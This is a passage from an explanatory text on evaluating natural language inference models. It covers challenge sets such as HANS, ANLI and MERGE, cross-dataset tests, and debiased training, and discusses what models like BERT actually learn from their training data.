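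Even those 261 pairs may not teach a model to attend to sentence structure. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could get these right with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves few pairs that require attention to sentence structure, such as the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

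McCoy and colleagues therefore built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They wrote 30 sentence templates and used a program to generate 1,000 pairs from each by filling in different words. Each heuristic gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which produces pairs like "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted".

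The dataset was designed to rule out other explanations for a low score. Most of the nouns refer to people, such as lawyers and actors, who could plausibly do any of the things described, so a model can't reject "The actor danced" as unlikely. When a template depends on using a verb in a particular construction, the verb appears in that construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

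HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because many of its pairs could be either neutral or contradictory. A statement that a judge helped an actor, for instance, suggests that the actor did not help the judge but does not rule it out. McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

### BERT's results on HANS

BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Its average over the 30 HANS templates was 55%. Since half of the pairs are entailments, random guessing would give 50%, and the average could suggest that the sentences confused BERT and it guessed. The separate averages for entailed and non-entailed pairs are very different:

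| Heuristic | BERT on entailed pairs (%) | BERT on non-entailed pairs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 100 | 16 |
| All 30 templates | 98 | 12 |

A model that guessed would score about 50% in both columns, while one that always answered "entailment" would score 100% and 0%, which also averages 50%. BERT and ESIM both behaved much more like the second model. ESIM averaged 99% on entailed pairs and 1% on the others.

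BERT did better on some kinds of pairs than on others. It got 0% of the pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", but did better with some conjunctions. It always correctly accepted that the banker ran from sentences like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors". It correctly rejected the same kind of inference half the time when the premise began with a word like "if" or "unless". So BERT was sensitive to the meaning of these words, though not reliably.

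BERT did best against lexical overlap on inferences such as the one from "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" to "The presidents saw the tourists", which it correctly rejected 39% of the time. But it also wrongly rejected 23% of the valid inferences from premises with a similar "and", so part of the 39% may come from a general tendency to reject inferences from such premises.

People find HANS harder than MultiNLI too. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers' errors were balanced, with 75% accuracy on entailed pairs and 77% on the others. The difficulty of the sentences therefore does not explain why BERT failed almost entirely on one side. (BERT did much better after training on similar items.)

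### Training on one dataset and testing on another

HANS contains only unusual, artificial sentences, and a model could fail on them but still handle ordinary ones from another source. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, MultiNLI or both, and tested them on data from other corpora. One of these was SICK, the set of simplified captions that Kalouli and colleagues later relabeled. These are the results for ESIM and BERT:

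| Training data | Test data | ESIM (%) | BERT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 66.4 | 80.4 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | SICK | 54.5 | 59.1 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare each result with the same model's score on the corpus it was trained on. BERT lost 3.6 points going from MultiNLI to SNLI and 14.9 points in the other direction. Because SNLI is the easier test, this comparison understates the first loss and overstates the second. It is fairer to keep the test set fixed and vary the training set. BERT scored 10.0 points lower on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI, and 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI when trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI. ESIM's corresponding gaps were 21.6 and 17.6 points, so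 pretraining probably helped a great deal.

Even BERT made about twice as many errors on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI as when trained on SNLI. This is surprising because workers wrote both corpora under nearly the same instructions, and SNLI's captions are simpler than most of MultiNLI's text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the two corpora may have different annotation artifacts.

The SICK results look even worse. BERT trained on SNLI does only as well as always answering "neutral", which is the correct label for about 57% of SICK's pairs. Some of BERT's errors, however, come from a difference in how the datasets were labeled. BERT chose contradiction for a pair about a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a road covered with dead leaves. SICK's workers, who were not told to assume that both sentences described the same event, chose neutral.

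Kalouli and colleagues' relabeling, which changed about 11% of SICK's labels, gives a rough limit on how much differences in labeling matter. If BERT had given the experts' label on all of those pairs, its score would have risen from about 57% to 68%, still far below the roughly 90% that RoBERTa reached on SICK after training on SICK's own labels. Differences in labeling therefore explain only part of the loss, unless the experts' rules also differ a lot from those that SNLI's workers followed.

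### Adversarial NLI

A fixed test goes out of date as models improve. To build *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to look for a model's weaknesses. A Mechanical Turk worker received a short passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model then labeled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

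When a worker fooled the model, two other people checked the label. If they disagreed with each other, a third person decided. In one example, the passage contrasts melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The model labeled the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as entailment. The correct label is contradiction, although one of the three checkers chose neutral.

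Nie and colleagues ran three rounds and trained a stronger model after each of the first two. The last column gives the share of workers' attempts that fooled the model and passed the check.

| Round | Model to fool | Source of the passages | Confirmed errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3 |
| 2 | RoBERTa models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset called FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1 |
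| 3 | RoBERTa models trained on all of these and round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and RTE | 8.6 |

In rounds 2 and 3, the program picked a RoBERTa model at random from a group of similar ones for each attempt, to stop workers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. Workers needed an average of 6.4 attempts per passage to fool the models in each of these rounds, up from 3.4 in round 1.

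The test sets contain only confirmed errors, 3,200 in all, divided equally among the three labels. Training on the ordinary benchmarks was not enough to do well on them:

| Model | Training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | SNLI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
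| XLNet | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | SNLI, ANLI | 70.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 | 91.0 |

BERT scored 0.0% in round 1 because Nie and colleagues chose test items that had fooled it. The score doesn't measure how often BERT fails on pairs that nobody selected. Even the workers who were trying to fool it succeeded less than a third of the time. RoBERTa's 47.6% in round 1 is more informative, because the workers were not trying to fool RoBERTa.

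In rounds 2 and 3, the workers were trying to fool RoBERTa, yet BERT also did worse than random guessing on the items they found. Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses common to this class of models. However, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) argues that workers try many kinds of reasoning at first and then converge on those that are hardest for the particular model they face. ANLI scores therefore depend on which models the dataset was built against, as well as on how hard the inferences are.

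The Qwen row comes from *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (September 2026), in which Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model beat the 2019 RoBERTa by 8 points in round 2 and 11 in round 3, but it still got more than 40% of the items wrong in both rounds, despite training on ANLI.

Boufouss and colleagues also trained a version that received only lists of simple facts extracted from each sentence, such as that a girl can play. Trained only on SNLI, this version scored 89% on SNLI but between 28% and 33% on the three ANLI rounds, no better than guessing. The detail lost in extraction can't fully explain the low ANLI scores, because the same version reached between 45% and 58% after training on ANLI. At least for this small model, high accuracy on SNLI still did not carry over to ANLI in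 2026.

### Replacing or swapping one word

ANLI's passages are longer than SNLI's captions, and many of its hypotheses are deliberately tricky. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) instead uses items that are easier for people than SNLI's. Each hypothesis is a premise from SNLI's training set with one word or short phrase replaced. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same scene. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" produced an entailment.

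Every replacement word also occurred in SNLI's training data, so a model could not fail just because a word was new. Three workers checked each pair. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1% on the resulting 8,193 pairs, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. Yet models trained on SNLI were 22 to 33 points less accurate on these pairs than on SNLI. ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and that of DAM, which aligns similar words in the two sentences, fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. Adding MultiNLI to the training data reduced ESIM's drop to 11 points.

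The overall scores need careful interpretation because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every model in the study. The models clearly did not have that bias. ESIM was right on 99.7% of synonym pairs and DAM on 97.5%, but both often missed contradictions created by changing one word in otherwise identical sentences. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the high word overlap rather than on recognizing synonyms, which would fit the later results on HANS.

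Accuracy also varied greatly with the kind of word. ESIM correctly labeled 96% of the contradictions between colors, such as "red" and "blue", but only 25% of those between countries and 3% of those between planets. Colors appear often in SNLI, but planets rarely do. To test whether frequency mattered, Glockner and colleagues counted how often each pair of words appeared in SNLI's training contradictions, with one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis.

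| Occurrences in training contradictions | ESIM's accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 1–4 | 70.6 |
| 5–9 | 91.4 |
| 10–49 | 92.1 |
| 50–99 | 97.5 |
| 100 or more | 98.5 |

ESIM had apparently learned many separate facts about which words exclude each other. If it had learned a general way to recognize things that can't both be true, it should have done better on unseen word pairs, provided it had enough information about the words. It may have lacked that information, because it began with only a simple numerical representation of each word, and these representations tend to be similar for words used in similar contexts, such as "Mexico" and "Peru".

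KIM, a version of ESIM that also uses WordNet, a dictionary-like database, scored 83.5%. Its advantage did not extend to other corpora. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained KIM on SNLI and tested it on SICK, it scored 55.8%, about the same as the other models. All the models that Glockner and colleagues tested predate BERT, whose pretraining gives it far more information about words.

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, made even smaller changes. They took pairs from SNLI's training set and swapped a word in the premise with a related word in the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is that a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, which entails the hypothesis that a pair of siblings are on a bridge. After the swap, the girl hugs her brother on a bridge in the premise, and the siblings are on a footbridge in the hypothesis. The correct label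 is now neutral, since not every bridge is a footbridge.

ESIM scored 90% on the original pairs with a general word and a more specific one, but only 32% on the swapped pairs whose correct label had changed, slightly worse than guessing. DAM scored 51% on those swapped pairs. When the swap left the label unchanged, as with opposites like "sunset" and "sunrise", ESIM's accuracy fell only from 97% to 93%. ESIM tended to predict the same label whether or not the swap had changed the correct one.

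### Rewriting one sentence to change the label

People can also change a pair's label by rewriting one of its two sentences. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave crowd workers 2,500 pairs from SNLI. For each pair, some workers wrote two new versions of the hypothesis, one for each of the other two labels, and others did the same with the premise. They had to avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" to "An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair". The premise no longer entails that there is an elderly woman in the crowd, so the new label is neutral.

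BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on those with a new hypothesis and 54.3% on those with a new premise. The score was probably lower with new premises because the unchanged hypothesis still contained cues to the old label. A new hypothesis may lose those cues and gain some that fit its new label.

The cues strongly mislead a hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 69.0% on the original pairs but 15.4% on those with a new premise. Its answer stays the same when the premise changes. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both rewritten versions, and if it was wrong, it is right for one of the two. The classifier was wrong on 31% of the originals, so it should score half of that on the rewritten pairs, or 15.5%, very close to the observed 15.4%.

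By the same reasoning, a version of BERT that ignored the premise would have scored only about 5%. BERT scored 54.3%, so it often used the premise but still failed on almost half of the pairs. Some of the labels are debatable. One worker changed a woman cutting with scissors to a woman reading about scissors, and the new label for the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool" is contradiction, though she could be holding a pencil. Kaushik and colleagues had three people check each pair, but errors may remain. RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 73% on premises that Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote by hand in a similar way.

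In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the creators of every dataset make such edits. A *contrast set* is a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, usually with a different correct answer. In one example, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two chow dogs is true of a pair of images. Changing the dogs to cats, or their number to three, makes the sentence false.

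Gardner and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, *contrast consistency*, which counts a set as correct only if the model gets every item in it right. If a model gets three of a set's four items right, its ordinary accuracy is 75%, but the set counts as a failure. They made contrast sets for ten datasets, including some for reading comprehension and sentiment analysis but not SNLI or MultiNLI. Accuracy on the altered items was up to 25% lower than on the originals.

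### MERGE: changing the words but keeping the inference

Contrast sets and challenge sets remove or reverse cues that a model may rely on. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025, revised 2026) tests whether models fail even when the cues remain. It changes only a word that both sentences share and keeps each item's reasoning, grammar and word overlap.

One item has the premise "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" and the hypothesis "A yellow dog is running outdoors." The label is entailment because a field is outdoors, regardless of the dog's color. Replacing "yellow" with "teenage" in both sentences makes the item slightly odd but doesn't change the label or the reason for it.

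Language models that predict missing words suggested the replacements. A program kept a word only if it was the same part of speech as the original, was at least as probable as the original in that position, did not already occur in the sentence and fitted both sentences. Zgreabăn and colleagues then sampled 20 variants for each kind of word replaced. In a final check of 100 variants per dataset, they judged 91% from SNLI and at least 98% from MultiNLI to be good. A hypothesis-only classifier still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI variants, which means that many of the old cues remained.

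MERGE scores each original item by its whole family of variants. If a model labels 13 of 20 variants of the yellow dog item correctly (65%), the item counts as correct at a 60% threshold but wrong at an 80% threshold. Ordinary per-item accuracy would count 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Per-family accuracy is the share of original items that pass the threshold, so it depends on whether a model's errors are concentrated in a few families or spread over many.

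The models included fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and two prompted language models. Most were about as accurate on individual variants as on the original items. Per-family accuracy fell as the threshold rose. It typically equaled accuracy on the original items at a threshold of about 50%, and the highest such threshold was 58%. From 60% upward, per-family accuracy was significantly lower. Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalize poorly.

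The 50% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the threshold at which per-family accuracy matches per-item accuracy doesn't show how large the gap is at other thresholds. A family with 65% of its variants right passes every threshold up to 65% and fails every higher one. So if all families are the same size, per-family accuracy averaged over all thresholds equals per-item accuracy. Since per-family accuracy can only fall as the threshold rises, the two will usually be equal somewhere in the middle. With a per-item accuracy of 90%, they would match at a threshold of 50% whether per-family accuracy fell steadily from 92% to 88% or from 100% to 80%.

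Zgreabăn and colleagues report that models correctly labeled 97% of the variants of items they had originally labeled correctly, which is a better guide to the size of the gap between per-item and per-family accuracy. With an average error rate of 3%, fewer than 15% of those families could fail a threshold of 80%, because a family fails only if the model gets more than 20% of its variants wrong. But with 20 variants per family, 3% is an average of 0.6 errors, so up to 60% of the families could contain at least one. The gap is therefore limited at moderate thresholds but could be very large if a model has to get every variant right.

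Some consistent failures probably come from the labels. The fine-tuned models failed on every variant of 30 original items from SNLI and MultiNLI, and annotators had disagreed substantially on two-thirds of these items. In one, the premise is that a man and a woman sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of their latest novel. Three of the five annotators chose entailment, which became the gold label. But the premise doesn't say that the two people wrote the books, or that the books are novels.

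## What success or failure on other data proves

A finite set of labeled examples always fits more than one rule. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, and it affects what we can conclude from results on HANS, ANLI and similar tests. Suppose a model is trained on only the four pairs below to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. It could learn entailment. It could also learn an *overlap rule*, which accepts a hypothesis if all its words occur in the premise, or an *order rule*, which also requires the words to occur in the same order.

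| Use | Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap rule | Order rule | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The old dog barked | The dog barked | yes | yes | yes |
| Training | Two women sang loudly | Two women sang | yes | yes | yes |
| Training | The nurse thanked the doctor | The nurse was tired | no | no | no |
| Training | The children ate apples | The children slept | no | no | no |
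| Challenge | The nurse thanked the doctor | The doctor thanked the nurse | yes | no | no |
| Challenge | The doctor near the nurse slept | The nurse slept | yes | yes | no |

All three rules score 100% on the training pairs and would score 100% on a million more pairs of the same kind, so held-out accuracy can't show which rule the model learned. A model that learned the overlap rule fails when the nurse and doctor are swapped. A model that learned the order rule gets that pair right for the wrong reason and fails only on the last pair.

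MultiNLI is much more varied than this. Few of its entailments have complete word overlap, so a model needs far more than the overlap rule to score 84%. But only about one training pair in 1,500 contradicts the rule. At that rate, accepting every hypothesis with complete overlap would cause about seven errors in a test set of 10,000 pairs, lowering accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, ran something close to the toy example on Meta's Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned it on MultiNLI and then on computer-generated pairs, which they selected so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. The new data contained no counterexamples to the overlap rule, and the model moved toward it. Its accuracy on HANS pairs with complete overlap but no entailment fell toward zero.

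### Four explanations of a failure

Suppose a model wrongly answers that the doctor thanked the nurse. There are at least four possible reasons for a failure like this:

- The model lacks the concept of entailment, perhaps because models of its type cannot learn it.
- The training data did not settle which rule was the intended one.
- The test items are odd or have wrong labels.
- The test's labels follow a different convention, for instance about whether two sentences describe the same boat.

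Researchers can check a test for odd or mislabeled items by giving it to people. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS, so its labels are mostly sound. Researchers can check for a change in labeling convention by relabeling the test, as Kalouli and colleagues did with SICK. Such a change is fairly unlikely to affect results on HANS, because it merges neutral and contradiction, the two labels usually at issue when people disagree about whether two sentences refer to the same thing.

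A missing concept and inadequate data are harder to separate, partly because both problems can affect the same model. If MultiNLI led BERT to the overlap rule, we can blame MultiNLI, but BERT still follows the rule. Someone choosing between types of model has reason to ask whether better data would have helped, but the argument that a high score shows a model has learned a concept is about the classifier that achieved the score.

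### Fine-tuning on a few challenge items

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell whether a model fails on challenge items because its training data is weak or because the model itself is. They train a model on the original dataset and test it on both the original and the challenge items. Then they fine-tune it on a small number of challenge items and repeat both tests.

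| Challenge score afterwards | Original score afterwards | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises to about the original score | Unchanged | The original data lacked variety |
| Stays low | Unchanged | The model has a more basic weakness |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their artifacts or label proportions |

They tried this with ESIM and DAM on five challenge sets that other researchers had made by altering MultiNLI pairs. One set adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". After training on only 100 such items, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost and did as well as before on MultiNLI, so its original failure probably came from a gap in the training data. Extra training hardly helped with misspelled words, as in "I have disobeyed your ordets", even for a version of ESIM that also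 processed words letter by letter.

On a set about quantities, ESIM again needed only 100 training items to catch up, but its accuracy on MultiNLI dropped substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly label more than 80% of this set. For instance, 35% of its items have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those are neutral.

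ESIM had probably learned the challenge set's own cues, which is a general risk of the method. A drop in the original score can reveal the problem, but a new shortcut that applies only to the challenge items wouldn't lower that score. Liu and colleagues tested only models older than BERT, but *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar result for RoBERTa on an NLI task whose premises are tables. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered items raised accuracy on such items but lowered it on the original test sets.

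### Fair tests

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, ask an earlier question, whether the training data contain enough information to make success possible. Their example uses short logical formulas. T means true and F means false. The symbol ¬ reverses a value, and ε leaves it unchanged. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then", which is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. A learner sees four formulas, with the value of the right side and of the whole:

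| Formula | Right side | Whole formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | T |

The learner has now seen ¬ and ε applied to both values, and ⇒ applied to all four combinations, so it can work out formulas it has never seen. For example, the right side of T ⇒ ¬T is F, and T ⇒ F is false. Without the first row, the test would be unfair, because the other three formulas are all true and the rule "every formula is true" would fit them.

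Geiger and colleagues call a training set *fair* if a simple learner can learn the whole task from it by memorizing what each part does to each input. They reject some earlier tests as unfair by this standard, including one from 2018 that tested models on a type of logical equivalence after removing every example of it from the training data.

Geiger and colleagues then built a fair NLI task from artificial sentences such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". It was difficult because it combined "every", "some", "no", "not every" and negation. Four standard neural networks scored 47% to 54% on new pairs, although one had reached 98% on its training pairs. A network designed to match up the corresponding parts of the two sentences scored 90%. It learned from the same data, so the others failed because of a weakness in the models. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to the way most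 of them compress each sentence separately before comparing the two. BERT reads both sentences together, so this explanation may not apply to it.

Fairness in this sense assumes a simple learner that already knows how the parts of a sentence combine. For a learner without that knowledge, the same data would still fit other rules. The learner also needs the correct answer for every intermediate step, and when Geiger and colleagues withheld them, all the networks failed. MultiNLI doesn't include those answers, so nobody can show in this way that HANS is a fair test of models trained on MultiNLI.

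### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give more direct evidence that training on MultiNLI doesn't determine which rule a model learns. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, each time with the same pretrained weights and training pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the pairs and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

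| Test | Lowest run (%) | Mean (%) | Highest run (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, all invalid lexical overlap inferences | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Of these, swapped subject and object | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Of these, sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI pairs. Yet one run always accepted inferences such as "the senators mentioned the artist, so the artist mentioned the senators", while another rejected two-thirds of them. This difference did not show up in accuracy on MultiNLI. BERT's score of 16% on these overlap pairs in the original HANS study came from one training run, and another run could therefore easily have scored 40%.

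McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance differences in training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that found the 100 runs fall into two groups. Roughly, one can gradually change one model's weights into those of another in the same group without the error rising much, but not into those of a model in the other group. The groups match the split between runs that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and runs that did very badly.

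Even the luckiest run did not learn the intended rule, since it still accepted 45% of the invalid overlap inferences. No run scored above 14% on invalid subsequence inferences.

### Rare counterexamples

Pretrained models do seem to learn from the few MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) counts 727 of these pairs, nearly three times as many as the original HANS study, presumably because the two studies match words differently. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. As they removed more, accuracy on HANS fell, and most pretrained models ended up near chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

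The counterexamples were not enough by themselves. Tu and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on the same data, and it scored 49.9% on HANS. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, its larger version 71.4% and the larger RoBERTa 77.1%. Pretraining let the models learn more from a few hundred counterexamples.

The length of training also mattered. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI leveled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers commonly stop training when the benchmark score stops improving, so they may end up with a model that has learned a worse rule than it could have learned from the same data.

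Other patterns are harder to pick up. Tu and colleagues also trained models to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The training set contains 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. They tested the models on a challenge set of such pairs, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pretrained models scored 36% to 43%, about the same as models without pretraining. When they trained models on about 12,000 items from the challenge set, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%. With the same number of items from HANS, accuracy quickly reached 100%. HANS has only 30 sentence templates, so a model that does well on it after training on its items may have learned little more than the templates.

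### What BERT already knew about syntax

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. One is that pretraining never taught BERT the relevant syntax, in which case it should need many examples of each syntactic construction to improve. The other is that BERT learned the syntax, but training on MultiNLI did too little to make BERT use it when choosing a label. In that case, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions.

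"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" created new training pairs by swapping the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI. For example, it paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair neutral. Adding 1,215 such pairs to the training data raised average accuracy from 28% to 73% on examples where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Most of the gain came with the first 405 pairs. Adding pairs of randomly scrambled sentences with random labels did not help.

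The improvement spread to some other constructions. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses, although the new pairs were not designed to teach that construction, and from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases. It reached only 13% on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had most of the syntactic information it needed but failed to use it, and that it may lack what it needs for passives.

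A simpler rule, that a change in word order means no entailment, would produce much the same pattern. The hypothesis changes the premise's word order in the published examples with a swapped subject and object, a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, but keeps it in the passive example. A model that had learned this rule from the swapped sentences would therefore succeed on the first three kinds and fail on passives. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order stays the same. The gains probably reflect some sensitivity to sentence structure, but less than the figures for relative clauses suggest.

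If Min and colleagues are right, BERT learned during pretraining to represent who did what to whom, but the classifier produced by fine-tuning on MultiNLI did not learn to use that information for inference. Similarly, a person who knows who thanked whom in "The nurse thanked the doctor" but still concludes that the doctor thanked the nurse has understood the sentence and failed at the inference.

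### The paradox of learning to reason

A model may not learn the right rule even when it could represent that rule. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on a restricted set of logic problems written in natural language. They showed that some setting of BERT's weights would carry out the correct reasoning perfectly. After training, BERT was almost always right on new problems sampled in the same way as the training problems, but it failed on problems sampled differently from the same set.

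Zhang and colleagues found that BERT had learned statistical features of the problems instead of the reasoning. BERT can represent the correct rule, so limited capacity does not explain its failure on other data. Odd items or changed conventions are also unlikely to explain it, because logic determines the answers and both samples came from the same set of problems.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these features, which did not come from careless annotators, are inherent in reasoning problems and that removing all of them at once is infeasible. For example, a problem with more rules offers more ways to prove a conclusion, so the number of rules alone can help predict the answer. If the same is true of ordinary language, better instructions for crowd workers would reduce the cues in NLI datasets but not eliminate them.

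The finding shows that a model can reach near-perfect accuracy with the wrong rule even when it could have represented the right one. BERT might still learn to reason if it were trained on a different sample of problems or with a different method.

### Training against a known cue

*Debiased training* tries to make a model rely less on a known cue. In one common method, the *product of experts*, researchers first train a small classifier that sees only the cue, such as whether word overlap is high. They then train the main model so that the two classifiers' probabilities, multiplied together, predict the correct label:

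p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_cue(label)

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that for a pair with high overlap, the cue classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and each of the other labels 0.05. If the correct label is entailment, the combined prediction is already good when the main model gives all three labels equal probability, so the main model learns little from the pair. If the correct label is neutral, the main model has to give neutral 19 times the probability of each other label to bring the combined probability of neutral to 0.5. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs on which the cue is misleading. After training, the researchers discard the cue classifier and use the main model alone.

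Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether classifiers rely on automatically discovered cues in MultiNLI. A language model proposed surface patterns, and statistical tests selected ten that predicted a label. A language model then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. If this lowered the probability a classifier gave to the label associated with the pattern, the classifier had relied on that pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

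The table gives average accuracy over three training runs and the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varied between runs. The last three columns cover the invalid inferences for each of the three HANS heuristics.

| Model and training | All of HANS (%) | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 |
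| BERT, product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 5.1 | 52.0 ± 4.4 |

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI changed by no more than 1.2 points. The published averages imply that its accuracy on valid HANS inferences fell only from about 99% to 95%, so it did not simply answer "entailment" less often regardless of whether the inference was valid.

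The 45-point gain on lexical overlap is large but imprecise. With a standard deviation of 18.9, one run could plausibly score 35% and another 73%, and three runs are too few to estimate the average well. The best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 ordinary runs also scored about 54%, the debiased average, by luck. Their runs averaged 28% on the same pairs, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training here, so details of the training procedure also matter a good deal.

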